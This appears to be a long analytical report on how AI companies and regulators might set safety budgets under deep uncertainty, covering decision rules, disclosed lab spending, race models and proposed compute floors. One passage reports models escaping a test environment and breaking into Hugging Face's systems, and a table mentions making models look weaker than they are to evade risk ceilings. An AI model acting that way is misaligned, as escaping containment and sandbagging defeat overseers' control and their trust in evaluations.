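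Removing one threat can instead make it more worthwhile to remove another. If AI and a pandemic each have a 50% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving both is 25%. Eliminating one threat raises that chance by 25 percentage points, and then eliminating the other raises it by 50. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes a related effect, in which the risk of extinction makes people more impatient because neither they nor any descendants may live to enjoy what they save. The greater the danger, the less reason they have to invest in avoiding it. A government that believed it faced several large risks could therefore find each safety programme poor value on its own, even if paying for all of them together would be worthwhile.

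## How should one decide when the probabilities are unknown?

Every budget calculated so far depends on guessed probabilities. Jones guessed what spending a year's GDP would achieve, and Shulman and Thornley asked readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours. Some economists, engineers and philosophers think that when guesses are this rough, people should use a decision rule that doesn't require probabilities.

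### When is uncertainty deep?

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. Roulette involves risk. John Maynard Keynes, who made a similar distinction, gave the price of copper in twenty years as an example of uncertainty.

Policy analysts use the term "deep uncertainty" when no single set of probabilities is well supported. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) quotes a definition that applies when people can list the possibilities but can't rank them by likelihood, and also when they know only that they don't know. They may be unsure about a number in a model, the model's equations, or what the model should include.

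In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks AI may be a case where the probabilities are unknown. He doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the probability that AI does horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. He gives three reasons why a probability may be impossible to estimate: the event has no precedent, the parts of a system interact unpredictably, or too many factors affect the result. All three seem to apply to an AI catastrophe. They apply at least as strongly to the productivity of safety research, where curves A and B are equally plausible but lead to budgets that differ by a factor of twenty.

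Some economists deny that this kind of uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal those probabilities. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers. An observer could infer probabilities from the dogs' choices, but those probabilities wouldn't necessarily be good estimates of the danger.

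Complete ignorance is rare, though, and Sunstein thinks regulators more often face bounded uncertainty, where they know only that a probability lies within some range. This probably describes AI risk better than complete ignorance does, and it makes some decisions easy. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth adopting whatever the odds within that range.

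### One table and four rules

Suppose an AI company has to decide whether to give 5%, 25% or 60% of its research computing power to safety. The safety problem may be easy, so that a little work is enough. It may be hard but tractable, so that research removes much of the danger. Or it may be intractable, so that research hardly helps. The losses in the table, measured in points, combine the remaining risk and the burden of the budget, and lower is better. All the numbers are invented.

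| Budget | Loss if the problem is easy | Loss if research is productive | Loss if the problem is intractable | Worst loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 19 |
| 25% | 4 | 11 | 61 | 61 | 3 |
| 60% | 13 | 16 | 68 | 68 | 12 |

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In this example it favors 5%, because spending more would barely change the worst case. Focusing on the worst case therefore does not always support a large budget.

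*Minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares each option with the best one available in the same state of the world. If research is productive, the 5% budget loses 30 points when the company could have lost only 11, so its regret is 19. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the 25% budget. Gan uses minimax regret to choose a fixed rule for dividing computing power before the regulator knows how well safety research works.

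*Robust satisficing* means deciding what result would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it across the widest range of states. If the company can accept a loss of up to 12, the 25% budget is acceptable in two states, the 5% budget in one and the 60% budget in none, so the company would choose 25%.

Calculating an expected value requires probabilities. If the three states are equally likely, the average loss is about 30 at 5% spending, 25 at 25% and 32 at the third level, so 25% is best. If "easy" has a probability of 90% and the other two states have 5% each, the average losses are 5.4, 7.2 and 15.9, so 5% is best.

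The 60% budget does worse than the 25% budget in every state, so no sensible decision rule would select it. Choosing between the 5% and 25% budgets requires much less than a full set of probabilities. If the chance that research is productive is above about 14%, the 25% budget has the lower expected loss however the remaining probability is divided among the other states. If the chance is below 5%, the 5% budget has the lower expected loss. Someone who can't say whether the chance is 20% or 70% can therefore still maximise expected value by choosing the 25% budget.

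Sunstein calls it essentially arbitrary to assign equal odds when the probabilities are unknown. In the table, the best budget under equal odds depends on how the company divides up the states. If it lists seven different ways for the problem to be easy and gives all nine states equal odds, the 5% budget becomes the best one.

### Testing plans against many futures

Info-gap analysis, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, is one way to choose a robust option. It starts with a best estimate and measures, for each option, how wrong that estimate could be before the result becomes unacceptable. The best option is the one that tolerates the largest error.

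Suppose the company's best estimate is that "easy" has a 90% chance and the others 5% each, and that it can accept an expected loss of up to 12. With the 5% budget, about 11 percentage points could move from "easy" to "intractable" before the expected loss passed 12, compared with about 8 with the 25% budget. Under info-gap analysis, the company would therefore choose the 5% budget. But if it starts from equal odds, every budget already has an expected loss above 12, so none qualifies unless the company accepts a higher loss. This dependence on the first estimate is awkward because people use the method when they have little confidence in their estimates.

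In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) propose robust satisficing as a standard of rational choice when the probabilities are unknown. They think people who try to maximise utility in that situation may be deceiving themselves.

Robust decision making, developed by Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, uses computer simulations instead of a single best estimate. Mogensen and Thorstad describe how Robalino and Lempert used it in 2000 to compare three climate policies: a carbon tax, a subsidy for new energy technology, and a combination of the two. Robalino and Lempert's model simulated many different people and businesses deciding what energy to use. Some of its inputs were well known, such as the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide, but others were known only to within a range.

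The analysts used a search algorithm to choose 1,611 combinations of inputs to represent the full range of possibilities. They then identified the five inputs that mattered most to the decision and calculated each policy's regret as those five varied. The combined policy did better than the tax alone when it was reasonably likely both that climate change would do great damage and that new technologies would get cheaper or better understood as more people adopted them. In the last step, the analysts search the full range for futures in which the recommended policy does badly, and revise the policy if they find any.

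An AI company could do the same with its safety budget by simulating thousands of combinations of how dangerous its systems are and how fast safety research progresses. This could show which assumptions the choice of budget depends on. But the ranges would be harder to limit than in climate modelling, because nobody has data on safety research comparable to the physics and decades of economic data that climate modellers can use.

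### Is robust satisficing a rival to expected value?

One reason to prefer a robust policy is that the best policy under one estimate of the probabilities could be disastrous under others that fit the evidence equally well. Governments would run this risk if they followed the philosopher John Broome's advice on climate change, which is to estimate the probabilities as well as they can and then maximise expected value. In the table, a company that is sure the problem is easy picks the 5% budget and loses 30 points if research would have been productive.

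Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robust satisficing is meant as a standard of rational choice, and so an alternative to expected value, or as a heuristic that helps people with limited time and knowledge make better choices. A heuristic can be worth using even if expected value is the correct standard.

If robust satisficing is a heuristic, it needs a record of success. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that it has none for long-term policy, because the methods are recent and their results will take decades or centuries to appear. Existing studies cover how decision-makers use the tools and what they think of them. Evidence that older forecasting methods fail doesn't help much either, since it doesn't favour robust satisficing over any other replacement. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that the appeal of robust satisficing must rest mainly on its plausibility as a principle, though they leave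 room for indirect evidence.

Supporters of robust decision making still accept expected value in some cases. Lempert and his colleagues recommend ordinary optimising when the risks are well defined and robustness only when uncertainty is deep. They also say that robust decision making reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider, and doesn't determine the best strategy. Read this way, the method is easy to accept, but it doesn't settle which budget a company should choose.

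The economist Herbert Simon earlier used "satisficing" to mean looking at options one by one and stopping at the first that is good enough. Searching this way saves effort, but that doesn't explain why a company that already has three budgets to choose from should care only whether each is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad look for a better reason in voting theory.

One approach treats each set of probabilities that fits the evidence as a voter. Under a rule that Martin Starr proposed in 1966, each voter backs the option with the highest expected value, and the option with the most votes wins. If every possible set of probabilities for the table has a vote, the 25% budget gets 82% of the votes and the 5% budget gets 18%. If the company instead considers five slightly different budgets near 25%, and they split the 82% equally, each gets about 16% and the 5% budget wins with 18%.

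Robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which voters may support every candidate they find acceptable. If voters approve of any budget with an expected loss of 12 or less, the 25% budget gets about 16% of the votes and the 5% budget about 7%. Adding budgets similar to an existing one takes no votes away from it. This is a good reason to prefer robust satisficing to Starr's rule. But as Mogensen and Thorstad admit, other voting methods might be better than both, and some need no standard of acceptability.

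### Do the threshold and the list of states decide the answer?

A company that wanted a particular budget could often get it by changing the limit for what counts as acceptable. With a limit of 3 points, only the 5% budget is ever acceptable, so it wins. At 8, the 5% and 25% budgets tie. At 12, the 25% budget wins, and at 20 it ties with the 60% budget. At 60, the 5% budget wins again, because it is the only one that stays within the limit in all three states. None of these limits is obviously unreasonable, so the company needs a separate argument for the one it chooses, and should make it before seeing which budget wins.

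Many studies that use robust decision making define acceptable results by regret, which seems to avoid picking an absolute limit. Mogensen and Thorstad object that an option's regret depends on which other options are available. Suppose the company could also pause development, at a loss of 40 points in every state. This raises the regret of the other budgets in the intractable state. Their greatest regrets become 20 for the 5% budget, 21 for the 25% budget and 28 for the 60% budget, while a pause has a greatest regret of 39. Adding the pause changes the minimax regret choice from 25% to 5%, even though the pause itself is not chosen.

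A fixed limit avoids this. Mogensen and Thorstad also think it fits catastrophes better, because a runaway greenhouse effect that made Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. The drawback is that all plans that exceed the limit are treated as equally bad. With a limit of 12, a plan that cut the loss in the intractable state from 61 points to 13 would get no credit. If the limit is a maximum probability of catastrophe, the value of the future, V, also stops affecting the decision, which is welcome if one distrusts Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives but unacceptable if one believes it.

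The list of states can matter more than the limit. Suppose someone adds a fourth state, in which only very large-scale research solves the problem, with losses of 60, 55 and 20 for the three budgets. Minimax regret and expected value with equal odds then both move from 25% to 60%. Maximin stays at 5%. Robust satisficing stays at 25% with a limit of 12 but moves to 60% with a limit of 20.

Expected value also needs a list of states, but someone using it can give a far-fetched state a low probability, while minimax regret gives every listed state full weight. Under minimax regret, one should therefore pay Bostrom's mugger. If he is lying, paying him causes a regret of one happy day, and if he is honest, refusing causes a regret of almost 10^18 happy days. Even a promise of three happy days would be enough. Under maximin, one should refuse him, since the worst that can happen is losing the wallet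 for nothing, but one should pay Yudkowsky's mugger, who threatens to kill people.

Defenders of these rules could leave magical powers off the list, but that means judging them too unlikely to consider. Sunstein notices the same puzzle in the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's proposal to apply maximin only to realistic threats. Calling a threat unrealistic is already a judgement about its probability. So people who adopt these rules still need a threshold for small probabilities, with the problems that thresholds bring.

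Mogensen and Thorstad raise a subtler version of this objection. Counting the states in which a budget is acceptable ranks budgets the same way as assuming that all the states are equally likely and scoring acceptable results as 1 and others as 0. Counting sets of probabilities instead of states seems to require probabilities too, for which set is correct. Savage observed that these could be combined with the sets to give a single ordinary probability for each state. Someone who gives equal weight to the two sets used earlier, equal odds and 90–5–5, in effect believes that "easy" has a 62% chance and the other states 19% each.

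A defender can reply that no set of probabilities in the collection is the correct one. On this view, vague evidence calls for a vague state of mind, which the whole collection represents, so weighing the sets isn't betting on which is true. Mogensen and Thorstad think this reply might work, but they note that many practitioners describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that a correct set exists. The reply fails for counts of states, because exactly one state is true.

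The objection is weaker when one option is acceptable in every state where the other is. With a limit of 12, the 25% budget is acceptable in both the easy and productive states, while the 5% budget is acceptable only in the easy one, so the company doesn't need to weigh the states against each other. Hidden probabilities affect the choice when each option is acceptable in a state where the other isn't.

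### Precaution against catastrophe

Environmental law addresses unknown probabilities with the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. The Rio declaration says only that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. The stronger Wingspread statement calls for protective measures and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

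Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strong version of the principle because it gives no direction. Regulation and inaction both create risks, so a principle that forbids creating risks forbids every option. For AI, it would forbid both releasing a powerful system and withholding one that might have found a cure for cancer.

Three years later, in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) defended a narrower principle, that people should take precautions against worst cases when catastrophe is possible. One reason he gives is that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Another is that politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later. Neither reason conflicts with maximizing expected value. Only his third reason, the distinction between risk and uncertainty, could support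 a different rule.

*Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020) takes the same mixed view, calling maximin "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but attractive in four situations. In the first, the worst case is bad and fairly likely. In the second, it is unlikely but so bad that it still matters. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already recommend eliminating the worst case in both. In the third, the probability distribution has a fat tail, and in the fourth, there is uncertainty in Knight's sense, meaning that the probabilities are unknown.

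Gardiner's 2024 article focuses on that fourth situation and builds on the work of the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls thought maximin made sense when people can't judge the probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. Gardiner illustrates this with a choice between two gambles. In the first, the player either wins $100 or gets shot, and in the second, the player either wins $50 or gets a slap on the wrist. Most people would take the second if they had no idea of the odds.

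Safety budgets are harder because the gains matter. A pause is the cautious choice in the table, with a loss of 40 points in every state, and maximin selects it whenever it is available. But if the problem turns out to be easy, the pause loses 39 points more than the 5% budget would have, which is too large a difference to treat the gains as unimportant. Sunstein similarly argues that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also eliminate extraordinary improvements in health, safety and income. He thinks regulators should look at the best cases, which he calls possible "miracles", as well as the worst.

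A precaution can also cause a catastrophe. Suppose that in one state a pause lets a careless rival take the lead, with a loss of 70 points. The best choice under maximin is then the 5% budget again. Both sides can describe many frightening scenarios, and whether maximin supports stopping AI or carrying on almost as before depends on which side has thought of the worse one.

Applying the rule to several dangers at once is also ruinous. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities, along with other serious harms, some of them 90% likely. If the society pays to eliminate the worst cases, it may have nothing left to spend on the harms that are 90% likely.

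Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when the worst case of one option is much worse than that of the other, neither option offers vastly greater gains, and precaution isn't too burdensome. Where the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting for more information is unwise, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, and if people take too many, "so be it". That attitude is much easier to share when the excess is a few billion dollars of research than when it is a long delay to medicines that might save millions of lives.

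### More than one set of probabilities

People who don't trust a single set of probabilities can keep several, which philosophers call imprecise probabilities. Suppose a company thinks its evidence fits both equal odds and the 90–5–5 estimate. The 25% budget is best under the first and the 5% budget is best under the second, so the company needs another rule to choose between them.

Greaves's *Cluelessness* sets out three rules. The liberal rule allows any option unless some alternative is better on every set of probabilities, so the company may choose a budget of 5% or 25% but not 60%. The restrictive rule allows an option only if no alternative is better on any set, so it forbids all three budgets. Under the third rule, an option is definitely allowed only if it is allowed on every set, and definitely forbidden only if it is forbidden on every set. The 60% budget is then forbidden, and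 there is no fact about whether the other two are allowed.

Another rule uses only the most pessimistic set for each option. The worst expected losses are 30 for the 5% budget and 25 for the 25% budget, so the rule selects 25%. Mogensen and Thorstad object that such rules base the choice on the most extreme sets and ignore everything in between. The liberal rule has the opposite fault, because a single set that favours an option can be enough to permit it, even if the option is terrible on all the others.

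For a safety budget, the liberal rule has much the same effect as the incomplete preferences that Tarsney recommends. It excludes options that are bad on any reasonable view and allows the rest. But Tarsney's trustees may be undecided even when they know the odds, while this company could settle the matter by learning more about whether safety research is productive.

### Clueless about the long run

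Some effects of a safety grant will occur centuries from now, and it is hard to see how anyone could have evidence about them. Greaves begins with a smaller act, stopping to help an old lady across the road. This slightly delays other people, which changes who meets whom and when couples conceive, and so which children are born. Everything those children do is partly a result of stopping. The total effect is almost certainly much larger than the benefit to the old lady.

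Such effects don't tend to cancel out over time. In the theory of random walks, when many independent effects are equally likely to be good or bad, the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of their number. Four times as many effects typically make the sum about twice as large.

Greaves argues that this kind of ignorance about an act's distant effects shouldn't affect our decisions. For any story in which helping an old lady leads to a dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. The two possibilities cancel in the expected value, even though the actual effects don't. She calls such cases simple cluelessness.

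In complex cluelessness, the reasons on each side are of different kinds, and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other. Her example is bed nets. Saving a child's life affects population size for decades, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Foreign funding for health care may also reduce the pressure on governments to provide it. These effects could be larger than the benefit to the child. This report has so far compared a gift to AI safety with saving one life for $5,000, but that figure covers only the effect that is easy to measure.

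Gifts to AI safety seem to be in the same position, since safety research can also speed up the development of dangerous systems. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, the reasons for hope and for worry here aren't symmetrical, so a funder can't assume that they cancel out.

One response is to settle on a probability and maximise expected value. Greaves allows that this may be right, though it doesn't explain why the choice feels so uncomfortable. The liberal rule, which permits both options, doesn't explain it either, because people don't usually agonise over a choice between two acceptable options. She thinks the third rule explains it best, because under that rule people who want to do what is permissible would find no settled answer to follow.

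She is unsure whether the discomfort deserves so much attention. Decisions about going to war, raising taxes, taking a job or having children also involve strong reasons of different kinds, with no agreed way to weigh them. Most people make such decisions without being paralysed, and would think something was wrong with someone who couldn't make them. A funder who hesitates over a safety grant may be in no worse a position than someone choosing a career.

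## What do AI companies spend on safety, and why might it be too little?

AI companies set safety budgets whether or not anyone has settled how to make decisions under deep uncertainty. Outsiders rarely learn how large those budgets are. Anthropic and OpenAI both released figures in the second half of 2026, but they measured different things.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company divides its computing power, or compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, safety research took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026. Within the research that AI systems carried out, the share was about 12%.

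Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because they leave out work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute used to run safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous uses). It adds that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a leading model, so the share doesn't measure total effort. These points are reasonable, though Anthropic has an interest in making them. One week is also a short sample, since a single big training run could change the share a lot. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures.

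Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, when its revenue was $16.286 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Gan calculates from the company's accounts that at most 27% of compute spending went on serving paying customers. The rest, at least $6.5 billion, paid for research, model development, internal use and people who use Claude for free. If $6.5 billion went on research and 6% of that on safety, safety research used about $390 million of compute in six months. The figure would be lower if free users accounted for much of the $6.5 billion, and higher if it included work that serves both safety and other purposes. Either way, it is large compared with Shulman and Thornley's figure of less than $100 million a year for the whole field.

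Safety spending can also grow while its share of the total falls. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If a company's research compute grows fourfold in a year, it could cut safety's share from 20% to 6% and still do more safety research than before.

According to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026), OpenAI said in August that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute cost of whatever it covers. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this. The system would add 6% to the company's total compute cost if it covered 30% of its compute, and 1% if it covered 5%.

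OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. In July, models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber risk. Pausing training like this could cost a company far more than monitoring does, but the cost wouldn't appear in any breakdown of safety compute.

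### One company, five percentages

The table uses a hypothetical company to show how much the choice of measure matters. The company spends $2 billion on staff and $10 billion on compute, $7 billion of which is for research. Safety research accounts for $420 million of the compute spending and $400 million of the staff spending. Another $700 million of research compute goes to work that helps both safety and capabilities.

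| What is measured | Safety share |
|---|---|
| All compute | 4.2% |
| Research compute | 6% |
| All spending on compute and staff | 6.8% |
| Research compute, including work with both purposes | 16% |
| Staff costs | 20% |

A rival that reported spending 15% of its staff costs on safety would look more generous than this company at 6% of research compute, but the rival might be spending less on every measure in the table.

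Compute has the advantage of being easier to verify than the alternatives. Anthropic calls it one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. An outsider can count chips, and a cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. It is much harder to see whether an experiment is meant to make a model safer or more capable, and often the same experiment does both.

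Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider how to define capability research when companies have a reason to relabel their work. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research pass as something else. This definition suits a limit on capability research, but it makes safety shares look small. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log the chip-hours of every job. They think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. Anthropic's reported safety share is also about 6%, so a small safety programme might be hard to verify even with good audits.

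Published research is easier to count, but the counts are poor evidence about budgets. OpenAI's blog carried 59 research posts from 2016 to 2025 and Anthropic's carried 86 from 2021 to 2025, while Google DeepMind's index listed 233 papers since 2023. When a language model sorted these by title, the share about safety appeared to fall over time at Anthropic and rise at OpenAI. However, the count missed many of Anthropic's safety posts, which are on a separate website, and DeepMind's list includes a lot of science unrelated to its main AI models. All three companies also keep most of their best capability methods secret, which raises the safety share of what they publish. The counts also give a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project.

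### What became of OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. It set up a new "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to do the work.

The team lasted less than a year. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported that month, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that the team's compute had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The sources were anonymous and the team was on bad terms with management, but their account fits Leike's.

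The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the compute OpenAI had in 2023. You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. At that rate, a fifth of its 2023 compute would be less than 1% of its total by 2026, so OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while giving this research only that share. The pledge also had no schedule, and outsiders had no way to check it.

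### What a company stands to lose

A company may spend too little even if its managers estimate the risk correctly. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion faces the earlier curve A, on which the risk of catastrophe starts at 10% and halves with every $6.9 billion spent. The company can lose at most its own value, so V is $1 trillion, or 1,000 in billions. Its best budget is then 10 × ln(0.01 × 1,000), or about $23 billion. The best budget was $136 billion when V covered the lives of everyone on Earth.

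Spending $23 billion leaves a 1% risk. Another $10 billion would lower it to 0.37% and save about 50 million lives in expectation. But it would protect only $6.3 billion of the company's value, so a company that cared only about its value wouldn't spend it. On this curve, a company worth less than $100 billion would spend nothing, because the first dollar would protect less than a dollar of its value.

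On curve B the company would spend $9 billion and society $2.8 trillion, so the ratio of the two budgets grows from about six to about 300. These sums show why one would expect a company to spend too little, but they aren't evidence that any real company does, because both curves are invented. The $1 trillion the company could lose is one part in 80,000 of what society could lose. Economists call the rest an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the decision.

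A catastrophe would also kill the company's employees and shareholders. Adding the lives of 5,000 employees at $10 million each raises V by only $50 billion and the best budget by about $500 million. But if 100 million people own the company through their pensions, their lives are worth $1 quadrillion by the same measure, and together they should want it to spend about $92 billion. Each of them owns only a tiny stake, though, and few ever vote on a safety budget, while managers hear about the share price every day.

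A company also can't keep all the benefits of its safety research. If it publishes a better way to test models, its rivals can use the method for free. This benefits everyone, but it also gives each company a reason to wait for someone else to pay for the research.

### When does a race make safety worse?

So far the company has had no competitors. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a simple model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

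A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leading team is ahead by 0.2, everyone knows it, and e = 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can win by choosing slightly less than 0.3. That gives it almost a 30% chance of a safe victory, which it prefers to certain defeat. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety to 0.2, where the rival can't get ahead even by cutting its safety to zero. The leader then wins, but with an 80% chance of disaster.

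With e = 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4 without giving its rival a reason to undercut it. To win, the rival would have to cut its own safety level below 0.2, which would give it less than a 20% chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth as much to the rival as a 20% chance of its own success, because it gets half the value of the leader's 40% chance. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A company can therefore be completely safe if its lead is big enough or its rivals don't much mind losing to it.

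The table gives the average chance of disaster when abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any team's ability | Everyone knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The risk rises when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other and, surprisingly, when they know who is ahead. Two evenly matched teams that know each other's abilities also know that a small cut to safety will decide the race, while a team that doesn't know its rivals' abilities can't tell whether a cut would let it win. This is some reason to worry about publishing exactly how close the leading companies are, though publishing it might also help people outside the race to intervene.

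The model assumes that every unit of safety reduces speed by a unit, which isn't always true. A company can take compute for safety from what it uses to serve customers, rather than from capability research. In Gan's model, this delays no new capability, but the company loses revenue, which may hurt it later if it needs the money for more chips.

A newer model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) is, as Gan describes it, a race in which companies choose once how to divide their resources between speed and safety. A single planner could face the same choice, and a made-up example shows why the planner might choose differently from the companies. In the example, two companies have equal resources, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their total spending on speed. The chance that the winner's AI is safe equals the fraction of its resources that the winner spent on safety.

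If each company cares only about winning with a safe AI, both end up spending a third of their resources on speed, and the winner's AI is safe 67% of the time. If both halved that share to 17%, each would still win half the time and the AI would be safe 83% of the time, so both would be better off. But either company could then raise its speed spending to 27% while the other stayed at 17%. It would win 62% of the time, and its chance of winning safely would rise from 42% to 45%. A planner who controlled both companies would prevent this, because the other company would lose more than the first gained.

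These results depend on a rival being close behind. Gan's scenario assumes that a rival would need about a year to catch up, and none of the best policies Gan finds in the main cases delays any new capability by more than five and a half months. A company with about a year's lead could therefore slow down considerably and still stay ahead. It is unclear whether any company has such a lead, and two companies that both believe they are slightly behind will race hardest.

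### Forces that favour safety

Reputation gives companies a reason to prevent accidents that people will hear about. A training pause and a costly monitoring system followed the Hugging Face breach within weeks, so a public failure can evidently change a company's plans. Reputation protects less reliably against extinction, because there would be no bad publicity afterwards for a company to learn from. Visible failures still help if they have the same causes as the feared catastrophe, as may well be true when a model breaks out of its test environment.

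Customers, too, will pay for AI systems that follow instructions and don't delete their files or leak their data. But a business choosing between two models has little reason to pay more for the one that is less likely to kill everyone, because it benefits from the lower risk whichever model it buys.

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, could in principle make a company take other people's losses into account. It works well for harms the company can afford to pay for. If a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can pay at most $1 trillion, so its own expected cost is only $10 billion. Liability could not make a company pay for causing human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

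Founders who think AI could end humanity may spend more on safety than their shareholders' interests would justify, if the company's rules let them. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes such rules. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the directors, and the founders are to control 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. These arrangements give the founders and trustees a lot of freedom, but the duty to balance interests doesn't set a minimum for safety spending.

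AI companies also have to pay for their compute. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic has committed at least $542 billion to future compute and infrastructure. Anthropic could use more of that compute for safety, but it needs revenue to pay for the compute, and much of that revenue depends on having models as good as its rivals'.

Sincere concern about AI can make a race worse. Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic feels free to put its business first aggressively because it believes in its own commitment to safety. In the 2016 model, founders who are convinced that only they can be trusted with powerful AI have a high e, meaning they think a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster. They will therefore accept a good deal of risk to prevent it.

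Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, describes Anthropic's responsible scaling policy as a promise to stop building systems if their capabilities outran the company's ability to control them. Anthropic later weakened the pledge, and the institute's *anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its ai peers* attributes the change to competition.

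## Which rules can set and divide a safety budget?

Founders' convictions and public pledges leave whoever runs the company free to set the safety budget, and competition tends to push that budget down. A regulator who wants to prevent this, or a board that wants to bind its own managers, needs a rule that outsiders can check. Most proposals are of four kinds.

| Rule | What someone has to know | How a company could game it |
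|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of money or compute | How much goes to each use | Relabel other work as safety, or do restricted work on hidden computers |
| Ceiling on risk | The probability of catastrophe each company causes | Put pressure on the assessors, or make models look weaker than they are |
| Spend until another dollar no longer pays for itself | The value at stake and what the next dollar achieves | Claim that safety research hardly works, or that a little is enough |
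| Adopt every measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate | The cost and effect of each measure | Inflate the costs, or bundle a cheap measure with an expensive one |

### Fixed shares

A fixed share is the easiest rule to check but has the weakest connection to risk. Gan notes that in 2024 the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with other researchers, called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes *compute floors*, which are minimum shares of a company's computing power for particular uses. In its example, at least 70% goes to serving outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable.

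These percentages apply to different totals. When customers use 70% of the compute, a 25% floor for safety takes five-sixths of the 30% left for research. Bengio and his colleagues asked for a third of the research budget, including salaries.

The AI Futures Project and the forum writer ptd both propose safety shares that aren't based on an estimate of how much safety research the world needs. The AI Futures Project would start the safety floor at about 5%, low enough that little would go wrong if companies spent all of it on capability research, and raise it to about 25% once the rule was working. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) wants the share to rise with a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. ptd's 25% is the midpoint of the 20% to 30% of capital costs that nuclear plants often spend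 on safety. The analogy is weak because the nuclear share reflects the cost of parts that engineers know prevent a meltdown, such as pumps and walls, and nobody has a similar list for AI.

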